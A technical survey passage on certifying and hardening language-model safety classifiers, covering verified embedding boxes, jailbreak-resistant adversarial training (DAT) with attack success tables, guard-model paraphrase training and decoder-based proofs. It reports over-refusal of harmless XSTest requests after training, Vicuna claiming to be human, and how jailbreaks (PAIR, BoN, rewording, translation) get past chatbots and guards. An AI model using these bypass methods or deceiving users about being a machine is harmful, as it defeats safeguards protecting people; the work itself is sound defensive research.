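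The 2025 competition scored safeNLP along with 15 other benchmarks in its main track, giving the best tool on each benchmark 100 points. Under the scoring that allowed for small rounding errors in counterexamples, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 1,600, so no tool did better on safeNLP. NeuralSAT came second overall and PyRAT third. The 2026 competition still used safeNLP, and α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT in a field of thirteen. The 2026 rules were stricter, requiring a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated limits. As Ladner and colleagues explain, accepting an input slightly outside the region changes the problem, because a property can hold throughout a box and fail just beyond it.

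A tool earns 10 points on safeNLP for either a proof or a counterexample, so a high score doesn't mean that the classifiers are robust. A counterexample is a vector in the box to which the classifier gives the negative label. There may be no sentence with that vector, so a counterexample doesn't show that the classifier fails on a real sentence.

The proofs also depend on the verifier being free of bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, but in 2025 three of the seven tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had reported. Kaulen and colleagues list having tools produce proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

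### A correct proof about the wrong sentences

Suppose the verifier correctly proves that the classifier labels everything in a box as a question about being a robot. The box surrounds "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and its variants, including Vicuna's question about enjoying conversation. That question should be labeled negative, but its vector helped define the box. Training on the box therefore teaches the classifier to label the question positive, and the proof guarantees that the classifier makes this mistake.

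The theorem is true of every point it covers in the 30-dimensional space. But it is false to assume that every sentence whose vector lies in the box asks about being a robot. This assumption can fail because of a bad variant, as in Vicuna's case, or because the encoder places an unrelated sentence inside a box built entirely from good variants. Inspecting the box won't reveal either problem, because one can't run the encoder backwards to list the sentences in a region and can only test sentences one at a time.

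Casadio and colleagues do this with a third measure. The embedding error is the share of regions that contain the vector of at least one sentence known to belong to another class:

F = (number of regions Sᵢ with V⁻ ∩ Sᵢ ≠ ∅) / l,

where V⁻ holds the vectors of variants of negative sentences. The largest error they found for robot questions was 0.09%, or 3 of 3,400 boxes, which contained 101 of the 40,270 negative variants. For medical queries, not one of 12,709 negative variants fell in a verified box.

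The 0.09% figure seems to count errors only in verified boxes but divide by all boxes, because the number of misplaced variants changes with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same. About 744 boxes were verified in that experiment, so the error among verified boxes is closer to 0.4%, which is still low. Some of the errors may also be due to the labels. One misplaced variant was "You a chump", and the negative training data includes the scrambled "are robot you you a", which differs little from the positive word-level variants.

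However, this measure can't detect the error in the Vicuna example. V⁻ contains only variants of negative sentences, while Vicuna's question is a variant of a positive one. The method treats the question as positive too, so it counts towards generalisability instead of embedding error. This gap is significant because two annotators who checked a sample of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions each found the label wrong in at least a fifth of them. The embedding error mainly shows how well the encoder separates the two classes and gives little information about the generator's quality.

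The perfect result on medical queries is probably also partly due to the task, since medical and non-medical questions tend to differ in topic. Casadio and colleagues merged the dataset's levels of medical risk into one class. They expect details invented by Vicuna to be a bigger problem if a classifier had to tell the levels apart.

### Filters and approval systems

Casadio and colleagues intend the classifier as a filter in front of a large language model. If it labels a query positive, a simple rule-based system answers in place of the language model, for example with a fixed statement that the user is talking to a machine. They first tried instructing Vicuna itself to give such a statement. By their strict criterion, it did so for only 58% of the robot questions, and at least five times it claimed to be human. (Vicuna dates from 2023, and current models would probably do better.)

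For a filter, a misplaced sentence usually does little harm. Someone who asks whether the chatbot enjoys conversation learns that it is a language model, which is a slightly odd but harmless answer. Within a verified box, the filter can't make the more dangerous mistake of letting a robot question through, because it labels everything there positive.

An approval system can use the same kind of proof with regions that surround queries the language model may answer, so that everything inside them is guaranteed approval. Suppose one region surrounds "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of water?" and the encoder places the same question with "wine" instead of "water" inside it. The system would certainly approve the dangerous query, and its operators would have a proof that seems to justify the decision. Casadio and colleagues draw the same distinction: a safe sentence misplaced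 in a verified region meant only for dangerous ones is needlessly censored, while a dangerous sentence misplaced in one meant only for safe ones can be declared "verifiably safe".

A classifier that labelled every sentence positive would pass verification on every box, so verifiability means little without a measure of false alarms. Training on the boxes raised the share of robot questions that the classifier caught from 91.29% to 98.63%, but the share of flagged queries that were robot questions fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. With the largest encoder, the classifier caught 99.80% of the robot questions, but only 60.18% of its flags were correct. Flagging every query would be correct about 50% of the time, since half of the dataset consists of robot questions.

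Paraphrases that fall outside the verified boxes are the greater danger for a filter. Even in the best of the Vicuna experiments, more than three quarters of the variants of robot questions lay outside every box. The classifier may well label them correctly, and Casadio and colleagues suggest using its ordinary predictions alongside the verified regions. On altered test sentences, the classifier trained on the unfiltered boxes caught 94.66% of the robot questions, up from 71.86% with ordinary training. But this test result does not guarantee a correct label for any given question outside the boxes.

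## Training language models on a generator's output

Training on the boxes also helped the classifier of Casadio and colleagues with wordings that no proof covered, and some researchers use generated text only for this purpose. They train a model on a generator's output and measure whether it makes fewer mistakes, without claiming a certificate. The generator can be somewhat wrong, since a spurious paraphrase is only one bad training example among many and a missing one doesn't invalidate any guarantee. But the evidence for such a method depends entirely on the test, so it matters where the test inputs came from.

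Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use this approach to make chatbots refuse harmful requests more reliably. A chatbot that refuses an elaborate attack may comply if someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it. They think this happens because earlier adversarial training searched hard around each training prompt but used too few kinds of prompt. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), keeps the search and uses a generator to supply more varied prompts.

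### How the method works

The generator is LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Because it can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, it can generate prompts that might have led to a given answer. For each of 100 harmful requests, Hu and colleagues fixed a compliant answer and sampled 1,000 prompts. They tried these prompts on the model they wanted to protect, used an automatic judge to score the responses for harmfulness, and kept the 16 most effective prompts per request.

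Training then minimises

E[max over δ of (log p(y | x̃ + δ) − log p(r | x̃ + δ))] + λD,

where p is the model's probability, y is the harmful answer, x̃ is a generated prompt, r is a refusal, and the average E runs over the harmful answers and their generated prompts. δ is a change to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. The inner search looks for the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely compared with the refusal. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make that answer less likely and the refusal more likely. Because δ can be any vector, the search can follow gradients and doesn't have to correspond to real words. D measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets how much this counts. Without this term, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

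The objective takes the worst case over δ but only the average over prompts, so a rare wording that still works against the model contributes little. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier embedding-based training for this averaging and gives the hardest examples more weight. The search over δ is also effectively unbounded, because Hu and colleagues set the permitted radius to ten million and stop after 20 or 40 steps. This leaves no definite set that a certificate could cover, although they do prove a bound on how much an imperfect generator can distort the average loss.

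### Results on two chatbots

The table shows the percentage of 100 requests, none of them used in training, for which attacks obtained a harmful answer. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one of five attacks succeeded. One of these, the diffusion attack, uses prompts from a diffusion language model. The other four are GCG, PAIR, BoN and repeated sampling of the plain request, and the table gives the highest rate among them. The last column shows the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. CAT uses embedding perturbations without the generator, and MixAT combines them with prompts from other attacks.

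| Model | Training | Highest of four attacks | Diffusion attack | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B | CAT | 13 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-8B | Generated prompts only | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
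| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 14 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT does far better than the next best method on the any-attack measure, where lower is better, with 36% against 77% on Llama and 18% against 75% on Qwen. It needs both the generated prompts and the embedding perturbations. Training on the prompts alone stopped most diffusion attacks, but BoN still succeeded on 88% of requests.

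Training on more generated prompts per request also helped. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the diffusion attack's success rate on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at around 40%. The choice of prompts mattered more than the number. With harmless compliance held equal, the attack succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the 16 best prompts, 61% after training on the 16 worst, and 54% after training on a single good prompt. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator has to capture the prompts that naturally lead to harmful answers. A simpler explanation is that the model learns little from prompts it already refuses.

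The damage from training is clearest on XSTest, where Llama answered 66.0% of the harmless requests before training and 46.4% afterwards, and Qwen's rate fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. The generated prompts probably didn't cause the drop on Llama, since CAT had the same result without them. Scores on general-knowledge questions hardly changed, so such tests can miss this kind of damage.

### Testing with the generator used for training

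DAT's lead over MixAT comes entirely from the diffusion attack, which produces its prompts by the same method used for DAT's training data. On Llama, the other four attacks together broke MixAT on at most 10 requests and DAT on at least 8. On Qwen, they broke MixAT on at most 7 and DAT on at most 8. The ablations on the number and choice of prompts use only the diffusion attack.

The result still has some value. The test requests differed from the training requests, so the models must have learned something about the kind of prompt. The diffusion attack's prompts also worked on other models more often than those of GCG or BoN, which suggests that they expose a weakness the models share. On Qwen, DAT did better than CAT against PAIR (0% versus 14%) and BoN (2% versus 11%), although it also used twice as many search steps.

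Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) later retested the released DAT models in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*. The any-attack rate rose to 47% for Llama and 44% for Qwen. The diffusion attack succeeded less often than before, at 15% and 11%. The most successful attack was now PAIR, in which another language model writes the prompts. It succeeded on 38% of requests with Llama and 35% with Qwen, up from the 8% and 0% that Hu and colleagues reported.

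However, the new version of PAIR was stronger against every model. It broke the untrained Llama on 70% of requests, up from 30%, and the untrained Qwen on 92%, up from 45%. DAT therefore still prevents many of these failures, and on Llama it did better against PAIR than two older defences, which failed on 48% and 56% of requests. But the original 0% on Qwen was mostly due to a weak search.

### Safe answers without preserved meaning

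DAT's prompts, like the film reviews that Ren and colleagues generated, are not paraphrases of any original text. Hu and colleagues state explicitly that they want the model to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, and that they regard prompts as triggers whose meaning need not stay the same.

This is a sensible choice for refusals. If the generator turns one harmful request into another, the model should refuse that one too, so the change does no harm. But if the prompt becomes harmless, training on it teaches the model to refuse something it should answer. The filter gives some protection against this by keeping only prompts that drew harmful responses. The approach doesn't work for tasks where the right answer depends on the question. For example, a model that answers medical questions can't learn from a reworded question unless the rewording has the same answer.

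Having a single correct response may also encourage a narrow solution. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 responses to plain harmful requests from the DAT version of Qwen and found only 268 different texts, one of which made up 99.66% of the responses. When they forced the model to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, its direct refusals disappeared, but it seldom went on to comply. It mostly repeated itself or stopped.

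Other researchers do ask for invariance. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a successful attack as a failure to respond the same way to prompts that share an intent and differ only on the surface. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) train a model to behave identically with and without irrelevant additions to a prompt, using its own responses as the targets. Akhondzadeh and colleagues similarly train a model on the altered request, bringing its next-token probabilities closer to those of a frozen copy that reads the original.

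Their method lowered the any-attack rate to 8% on Llama and 14% on Qwen, though its training prompts came from the same attack families as the test prompts. The trained models still refused many requests needlessly. On XSTest, their Llama answered 44.0% of harmless requests and their Qwen 31.2%, compared with 42.4% and 50.0% for DAT in the same evaluation.

### Paraphrase training for guard models

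A guard model checks whether a chatbot's output is safe. It has to give different scores to different answers, so paraphrases used to train it do need to keep their meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found one guard that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Scores below 0.5 count as unsafe.

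Their method needs no human labels. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote answers to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. The same model then rephrased each answer and judged whether each rephrasing kept the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of those it accepted reached the similarity that people's ratings required. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92% but left just 6.5% of the truly similar pairs. (Most pairs in that set are not paraphrases, so the error rate among real rephrasings may well be lower.)

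The guard then scores every paraphrase in a set. If pᵢ is the score of paraphrase i and p̂ is a common target, training minimises the average of |pᵢ − p̂|. Using the mean score as the target pushed scores upwards. A guard that labels everything safe gives all paraphrases the same label, so labels can change less often even as accuracy falls. Training on the mean reduced the number of changed labels but lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark.

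Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target according to the shape of the scores:

1. They convert each score to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1.
2. They compare the gap between the median and the upper quartile with the gap between the median and the lower quartile.
3. If the upper gap is clearly larger, a few paraphrases have unusually high scores, and the target is the 25th percentile. If the lower gap is clearly larger, the target is the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it is the 40th, slightly on the unsafe side.

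For example, scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.39, but the target is 0.15, so training pulls the two high scores down towards the majority. When the scores are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, the target is 0.85. That target is right if all five answers are harmless, but if the last one scored 0.10 because Qwen had made it harmful, the guard learns to let it through.

Pinneri and Louizos trained six guards from three families. They counted a label flip when the score for at least one paraphrase fell on the other side of 0.5 from the score for the original answer. Training reduced the average flip rate from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, rose for five of the six guards, and the average gain across all six was about 1.6 percentage points. This gain is modest but convincing, because the human labels don't depend on Qwen's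 paraphrases.

The average flip rate gives equal weight to answers the guard first scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, regardless of the size of each group. When the answers are split at a score of 0.5 instead, flips became less common for all six guards among answers first scored unsafe, so rewording a harmful answer became a less effective way to get past them. Among answers first scored safe, flips became more common for five of the six guards, rising from 0.84% to 3.56% for the smaller ShieldGemma, for example. The scores became more reliable as probabilities for four guards but less reliable for both Granite Guardian models.

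One published example also shows how training for consistency can go wrong. The original answer is "Don't let anyone in." and the supposed paraphrase is "Prevent any unauthorized access." The larger LLaMA Guard scored them 0.21 and 0.90 before training, and 0.12 and 0.44 after, so it labeled both unsafe after training. But the supposed paraphrase excludes only people without permission, not everyone, so giving the two answers different labels may have been correct.

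### Rewordings from other sources

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on four styles absent from training (Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate English). For clearly unsafe answers, flip rates again fell for every guard, including from 84.85% to 27.27% for the smaller LLaMA Guard. For clearly safe answers, they rose for three of the six guards. Flip rates for ambiguous answers were still between 56% and 82% after training. Apart from two small handwritten sets, Qwen apparently produced all the paraphrases, including those in the new styles. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that training and test paraphrases may share stylistic habits, and they call for tests on wordings written by people.

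*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether the source of the training text matters. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same procedure, changing only the harmful prompts. One version learned from the rewrites of an attacker model that had developed its own strategies through reinforcement learning, and the other from PAIR prompts. Averaged over five families of attack, a score for how useful the harmful answers were fell by 43.2% for the first version and 28.6% for the second. The version trained on PAIR improved sharply against PAIR but much less against the other families.

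Models trained on broader data still had weaknesses. Against PAIR, the first version's score fell by only 20–28%. When Markasserithodi and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani, the score fell slightly on one benchmark but rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on the other. The model also answered only 44.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and 8% of those set in safe contexts such as games. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests.

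Hu and colleagues proposed DAT in response to two simple rewordings, translating a request and putting it in the past tense. They didn't test their models on either, so we don't yet know whether training on a diffusion model's prompts protects against them. The most encouraging result for transfer between writers is still the modest gain that Yu and colleagues found on DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases.

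## Proofs that pass through a generator's decoder

Training on generated text can make a model more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on texts the generator hasn't produced yet. A certificate over a learned perturbation set must cover everything the generator can produce from a latent region. For images, researchers have obtained such certificates by including the decoder in the proof. This is much harder for text because text decoders generate words one at a time.

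### From a code to a label

Let D be a decoder and h a classifier. Feeding D's output into h gives a single network,

H(z) = h(D(z)),

which takes a code and returns a label. The task is to prove that H returns the same label for every z in a latent set Z. Existing verifiers can attempt this without new theory, and the input is short. In one driving system described below, 8 numbers replace an image of 5,120 pixels. In exchange, the verifier has to bound every neuron in the decoder as well as those in the classifier.

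Z has to leave out extreme codes. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (2018) points out that a model with Gaussian codes can produce garbage when a code takes very large values, so a worst-case guarantee over all codes would probably be meaningless. The paper instead requires a property to hold with high probability over randomly drawn codes. This suits natural variation, but an attacker who can choose the code will look for the rare bad one. A threat model therefore needs a limited Z and a proof that covers every code in it.

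### Following a line through the decoder

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, take Z to be the line segment between the encodings of a portrait and its mirror image. They decode the points on this segment, which gives pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. They want to know whether a network that detects attributes such as "bald" gives the same answers for all of these pictures.

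Most verifiers enclose each layer's possible outputs in a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members. If the set contains two portraits, it must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless overlay of the two, so even the smallest convex set is too large. Mirman and colleagues tried two precise convex methods on 100 pairs of handwritten digits, and neither could prove anything.

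Their tool, ApproxLine, follows the segment itself. A ReLU network is linear between the points where a unit switches on or off, so each layer bends the segment into a chain of shorter ones. Tracking the whole chain gives an exact answer, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes and propagates the boxes by interval arithmetic.

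The tool also records how much of the original segment each piece represents. Suppose a box holding 60% of the codes lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, while a segment holding the other 40% crosses it. Then at least 60% of the codes get the right label, and the tool can add the exact share of the crossing segment that lies on the correct side.

The decoder for celebrity portraits had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676. Over 100 pairs of portraits, the upper and lower bounds on the share of codes with unchanged attributes were less than 0.002 apart on average, and took under 30 seconds to compute. For one portrait and its mirror image, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole segment. In another test, where moving along the segment added a moustache to a face, it proved this for 30 attributes. The "no beard" attribute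 stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the codes.

These bounds are very tight, but they don't show which network is wrong when the detector's answer changes. The decoder may have added some beard along with the moustache, in which case the detector's answer should have changed. Mirman and colleagues suggest trusting one network and testing the other, or trusting neither and testing whether they agree.

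### Directions that change one property

Images decoded from points between two latent codes can also vary in unwanted ways. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, note that a face may change gender as it turns, and that the path from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees might pass through a copy rotated by 90 degrees. Their framework, GCERT, instead searches for a direction v in latent space that changes a single property, and certifies the images D(z + tv) for all t from 0 to a chosen maximum.

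To find such directions, Yuan and colleagues compute the generator's Jacobian J at z, which is a table of how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. They remove the part of JᵀJ that they treat as noise and decompose the rest into perpendicular directions. They want these directions to have a property they call independence, which means that moving in one direction should not change the features controlled by the others.

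They also require continuity. For some constant C and all codes z and z′,

(1/C) · d(z, z′) ≤ d(D(z), D(z′)) ≤ C · d(z, z′),

where the distance between two images measures how much their content differs. The right-hand inequality rules out sudden jumps, and the left-hand one prevents two codes from giving the same image. Most generators don't satisfy this, so GCERT retrains them with an extra loss.

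Yuan and colleagues argue that, given both properties, the segment contains every image the change should produce and no others. A complete verifier could then determine whether a model is robust to that change. This argument seems weaker than the proofs that depend on it. The Jacobian describes the generator only near z, and perpendicular directions need not match properties that people would separate. The extra loss also appears to pull the image halfway between two codes towards the pixel average of the two end images, which ApproxLine was designed to avoid. The generator's ordinary training loss works against this pull. No inequality about codes can show that a real photograph of the change lies on the segment.

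In experiments, every decoded image stayed within the range set by the two ends across 10,000 checks on rotations, shifts and similar changes. On handwritten digits, a complete certificate took less than 4 seconds to compute. A classifier with three fully connected layers kept its answer for rotations of up to 41.1 degrees on average, and a six-layer convolutional classifier trained on altered digits did so for rotations of up to 90.0 degrees.

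Larger images required an incomplete verifier. On photographs of 256 × 128 pixels, the verifier proved that a driving network kept its steering decision for 96.2% of scenes in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. Some of the failed proofs may come from loose bounds rather than wrong decisions. The certification tools could not handle portraits of 256 × 256 pixels.

### Better decoders and harder proofs

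In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) measured how improving the decoder affects verification. They attached three decoders in turn to the same gender classifier and tried to prove that its answer stayed the same on 100 segments between a portrait and its mirror image. In the table, FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The last row shows their own method, which leaves the decoder out of the proof.

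| Network in the proof | Activations | FID | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 218.6 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 107.4 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| ResNet18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 89.6 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| No decoder | 64 | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 |

The verifier produced no proofs for the decoder with the most realistic images, even with about 800 seconds per segment. A blurry decoder is easier to verify, but it makes a poor specification because a proof will make the classifier wrongly appear to ignore any variation the decoder can't draw.

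Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid the decoder by splitting the classifier in two. The early layers turn an image into features, and an added invertible layer turns those features into a code. The verifier starts from a set of codes, runs the added layer backwards to get features, then runs the classifier's last layers forwards on them. The decoder's only roles are to help with training and to turn counterexamples into pictures. On the portraits, only 34% of the counterexamples decoded to an image that the full classifier got wrong, but a short search from each of the others found one that did.

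The rows of the table don't describe exactly the same sets, because the last method defines its set using the classifier's own early layers. It also works much better on segments than on full latent regions. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let every coordinate of a 32-number code vary at once, they could verify changes of at most 0.01 per coordinate, and for fewer than 10% of inputs. This region is tiny, since the codes roughly follow a standard normal distribution. A latent ball also varies all coordinates together, so it would probably be just as hard to verify.

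Proofs through a decoder can be quick if the latent space has few enough dimensions. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) compress greyscale images of 80 × 64 pixels into 8 numbers. They group the codes by the steering action that each image calls for and draw a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, around each group. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the decoder and the steering network together. For example, it checks that every code in the polytope for positive steering values produces a steering value of at least 0.

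The verifier proved all five properties for both steering networks on clean images, in under a second each. Direct proofs over pixel ranges took 3 to 5 seconds, though they covered different sets of images. When the autoencoder's training images also varied in brightness from 50% to 150%, one network failed two properties.

These results assume that reconstructing an image hardly changes the steering network's output. They also assume that every code in a polytope decodes to an image that calls for the same action. Parameshwaran and Wang present the second assumption as a lemma, but their proof only shows that each point in the polytope lies between codes with suitable actions. A continuous decoder could still map that point to an image where the road bends differently.

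A more recent study shows how much preparation a decoder may need. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, verify a decoder that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. They bound its worst reconstruction error rather than a classifier's answer. They had to replace the decoder's transposed convolutions, layers that enlarge an image, because α-CROWN doesn't natively support them. (Parameshwaran and Wang report using the related α,β-CROWN on a decoder with such layers.)

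For the largest decoder, the first bounds were useless because they allowed an average error above 1 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues then trained the decoder to have a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a network can magnify the distance between two inputs. The constant fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the bound on the error fell to 0.08.

Describing the noise accurately also helped. One kind of radio distortion rotates all the symbols by the same angle, so it can be described with 2 numbers instead of a separate range for every symbol. At the largest angle tested, using this description raised the number of certified cases from 19 to 192.

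As of 2026, proofs through a decoder seem practical for small images when they cover only a line segment or a few dimensions of the latent space, and sometimes only after special training. Paraphrase generators are far larger than the decoders in these proofs. Yu and colleagues trained one with about 3 billion parameters, while the largest language classifier with a deterministic proof in the survey by Casadio and colleagues has around a million.

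### What changes when the decoder picks tokens

Continuity is an obstacle as well as size. Yuan and colleagues suggest that GCERT could support text because generative models exist for text too, but they did not test this. Their continuity requirement cannot hold for a decoder that always picks the highest-scoring token, because such a decoder maps a continuous range of codes to discrete strings. Many codes must produce the same string, which violates the left-hand inequality, and an arbitrarily small step across the boundary between two strings changes the text, which violates the right-hand one.

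A toy decoder shows the problem. It takes one number z and writes two tokens, each either a or b. At the first position, a scores z and b scores 1 − z. The scores at the second position are the same, except that the token not used at the first position gains 0.4. The decoder picks the higher score each time:

| Code z | Text |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | bb |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | ba |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | ab |
| Above 0.7 | aa |

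Neither token changes between 0.31 and 0.49, but moving from 0.49 to 0.51 changes both, because the new first token also changes the scores at the second position. The scores are continuous in z until the decoder chooses the first token.

Now suppose a verifier has to cover all z from 0.45 to 0.55 and keeps only a range for each score. Either token can score higher at the first position, so the verifier has to allow for either one getting the extra 0.4 at the second. Its range for both scores there is 0.45 to 0.95, so again it has to allow either token. The proof therefore has to cover all four strings, and it fails if the classifier mislabels aa, even though codes in this range produce only ba and ab.

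Splitting the range at 0.5 solves this, since each half then gives one string. But in a longer text, the verifier may have to split again at every position. If three tokens are reachable at each of 20 positions, there are 3²⁰ possible strings, or about 3.5 billion.

A large number of strings doesn't by itself make verification impossible. Jia and colleagues certified reviews with 10³¹ variants by drawing one box around the permitted words at each position. Their perturbation set contains every combination of those words by definition, but a decoder produces only some combinations. Suppose a latent region decodes to just two texts, "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" If whole words count as tokens, the boxes for the first four positions allow "Am" or "Aren't", "I" or "you", "speaking" or "a", and "with" or "chatbot". So they also allow "Am I a chatbot?", which asks about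 the user rather than the system. The verifier would have to prove that the classifier labels this as a disclosure question too.

The two texts also differ in length. A decoder stops when it picks a special end token, so the length depends on the same kind of choice as the words. One extra word near the start shifts every later word by one position, and the box at each position has to cover all the words that might appear there. If the classifier tokenizes text differently from the decoder, the proof also has to pass through that conversion.

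Finally, each token requires another pass through the decoder, so a proof about 20 tokens has to bound 20 linked copies of the network. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, following even one segment through L layers of N neurons can take on the order of (N²)ᴸ steps. That is polynomial in N only if L stays fixed, and generating 20 tokens multiplies L by 20.

### Lists, soft tokens and parallel decoders

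The simplest workaround is to generate a finite list of texts and run the classifier on each, but this proves nothing about the rest of the latent region. Checking all 3.5 billion strings above would take about 40 days for one original sentence, at 1,000 texts per second.

One could also try to prove that a list is complete for a given set of codes. Along a segment, one could in principle adapt ApproxLine's method of splitting at the switching points to text. In a decoder made of ReLUs, the scores are linear on each piece, so one can find where the winning token changes, split there, and continue decoding each part with its own token. For the toy decoder, this gives exactly the table above. But the number of pieces could grow very large, and a segment is only a small part of a latent ball. The transformers that produce most generated text also use softmax attention, which isn't piecewise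 linear, so the splits would no longer be exact.

Another approach removes the jumps by using soft tokens, where the decoder passes on an average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one token. The joined network is then continuous, and a verifier can bound it in the usual way. But the classifier no longer receives text. At z = 0.4, the toy decoder's first scores are 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, and the standard softmax gives them weights of about 0.45 and 0.55. A proof about this mixture doesn't show what the classifier does with b alone, which is what the real decoder outputs.

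Sharpening the weights brings the mixture closer to the chosen token, but it also makes the network very steep near each point where the chosen token changes, which loosens the bounds there. A verifier can instead allow every reachable token at each position, along with all the mixtures between them. The proof would then be valid for the decoder's texts, but it would again have to cover unwanted combinations such as "Am I a chatbot?".

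Decoders that write all positions at once, such as the one in the text autoencoder of Meshchaninov and colleagues, remove the feedback between tokens. A verifier would need to bound only one pass, and padding to a fixed number of positions could handle different lengths. The output at each position would still jump from one token to another, and bounding each position separately would still allow combinations of tokens that no single code produces. This is probably the most promising design for a deterministic proof, although the decoder would have to be far smaller than current ones.

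A diffusion model doesn't necessarily have this advantage. LLaDA, which Hu and colleagues used to generate prompts, fills in missing tokens over several steps, and earlier tokens affect later ones. A proof of the whole process would therefore have to account for this feedback again. For a latent diffusion model, the proof can avoid the repeated steps by starting from the finished latent code, but then it covers only the decoder.

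Casadio and colleagues avoid token choices by using boxes in embedding space, and Hanspal and Lomuscio do something similar for images when they start from latent codes and skip the decoder. For text, this is currently the only one of these approaches with deterministic proofs over whole regions of sentence vectors.

### Smoothing over codes and what the attacker submits

Randomised smoothing can handle an autoregressive decoder as it is. Wong and Kolter used it on the codes of their image generator, and the same construction works for text. The smoothed classifier is

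s(z) = the label that h(D(z + e)) is most likely to return,

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. As with images, one estimates this label by a vote over many noisy codes. Because smoothing works for any function of a vector, the decoder may jump, feed tokens back into itself and produce texts of any length. It can even sample its tokens, as long as it does so independently each time.

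The input to s is a code. A certificate of radius R around a code z₀ guarantees, at the stated confidence, that s returns the same label for every code within R of z₀. An attacker, however, submits only a text, which might be t = D(z′) for some code z′ in that ball.

Running the ordinary classifier h on t gives no guarantee. Suppose h labels bb, ba and aa correctly in the toy example but gets ab wrong. Only codes between 0.5 and 0.7 produce ab, and with σ = 0.5 a noisy code lands in that interval at most about 16% of the time, wherever the noise is centred. The smoothed classifier is therefore right for every code, but an attacker who submits ab still fools h.

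The smoothed classifier needs a code for the submitted text t, so the system can use an encoder E and compute s(E(t)). The guarantee then applies if E(t) lies within R of z₀, but the attacker's choice of z′ doesn't ensure this, because encoding a decoded text may not return the original code. For the best autoencoder of Meshchaninov and colleagues, decoding and re-encoding changed the code by a mean squared difference of 0.499 per coordinate, which would be a distance of about 7 in a space with 100 such coordinates. With σ = 1, even 10,000 unanimous samples certify a radius of only about 3.2.

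In a conditional generator like Wong and Kolter's, the decoder needs the original input x as well as the code. A deployed system that receives only an altered text does not have x, so it can't reproduce the function the certificate describes.

A guarantee does survive for an unconditional decoder if the deployed system always encodes the text, adds noise, decodes, classifies and takes the vote. With z₀ = E(x), it covers the perturbation set

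{t : ‖E(t) − E(x)‖ ≤ R}.

This set contains real texts, and anyone can check whether a given text belongs to it. But the encoder defines the set, so it may leave out some texts that the decoder produces from the latent ball and include others that the decoder never produces. Each query also requires decoding many texts, which is much slower than running h once.

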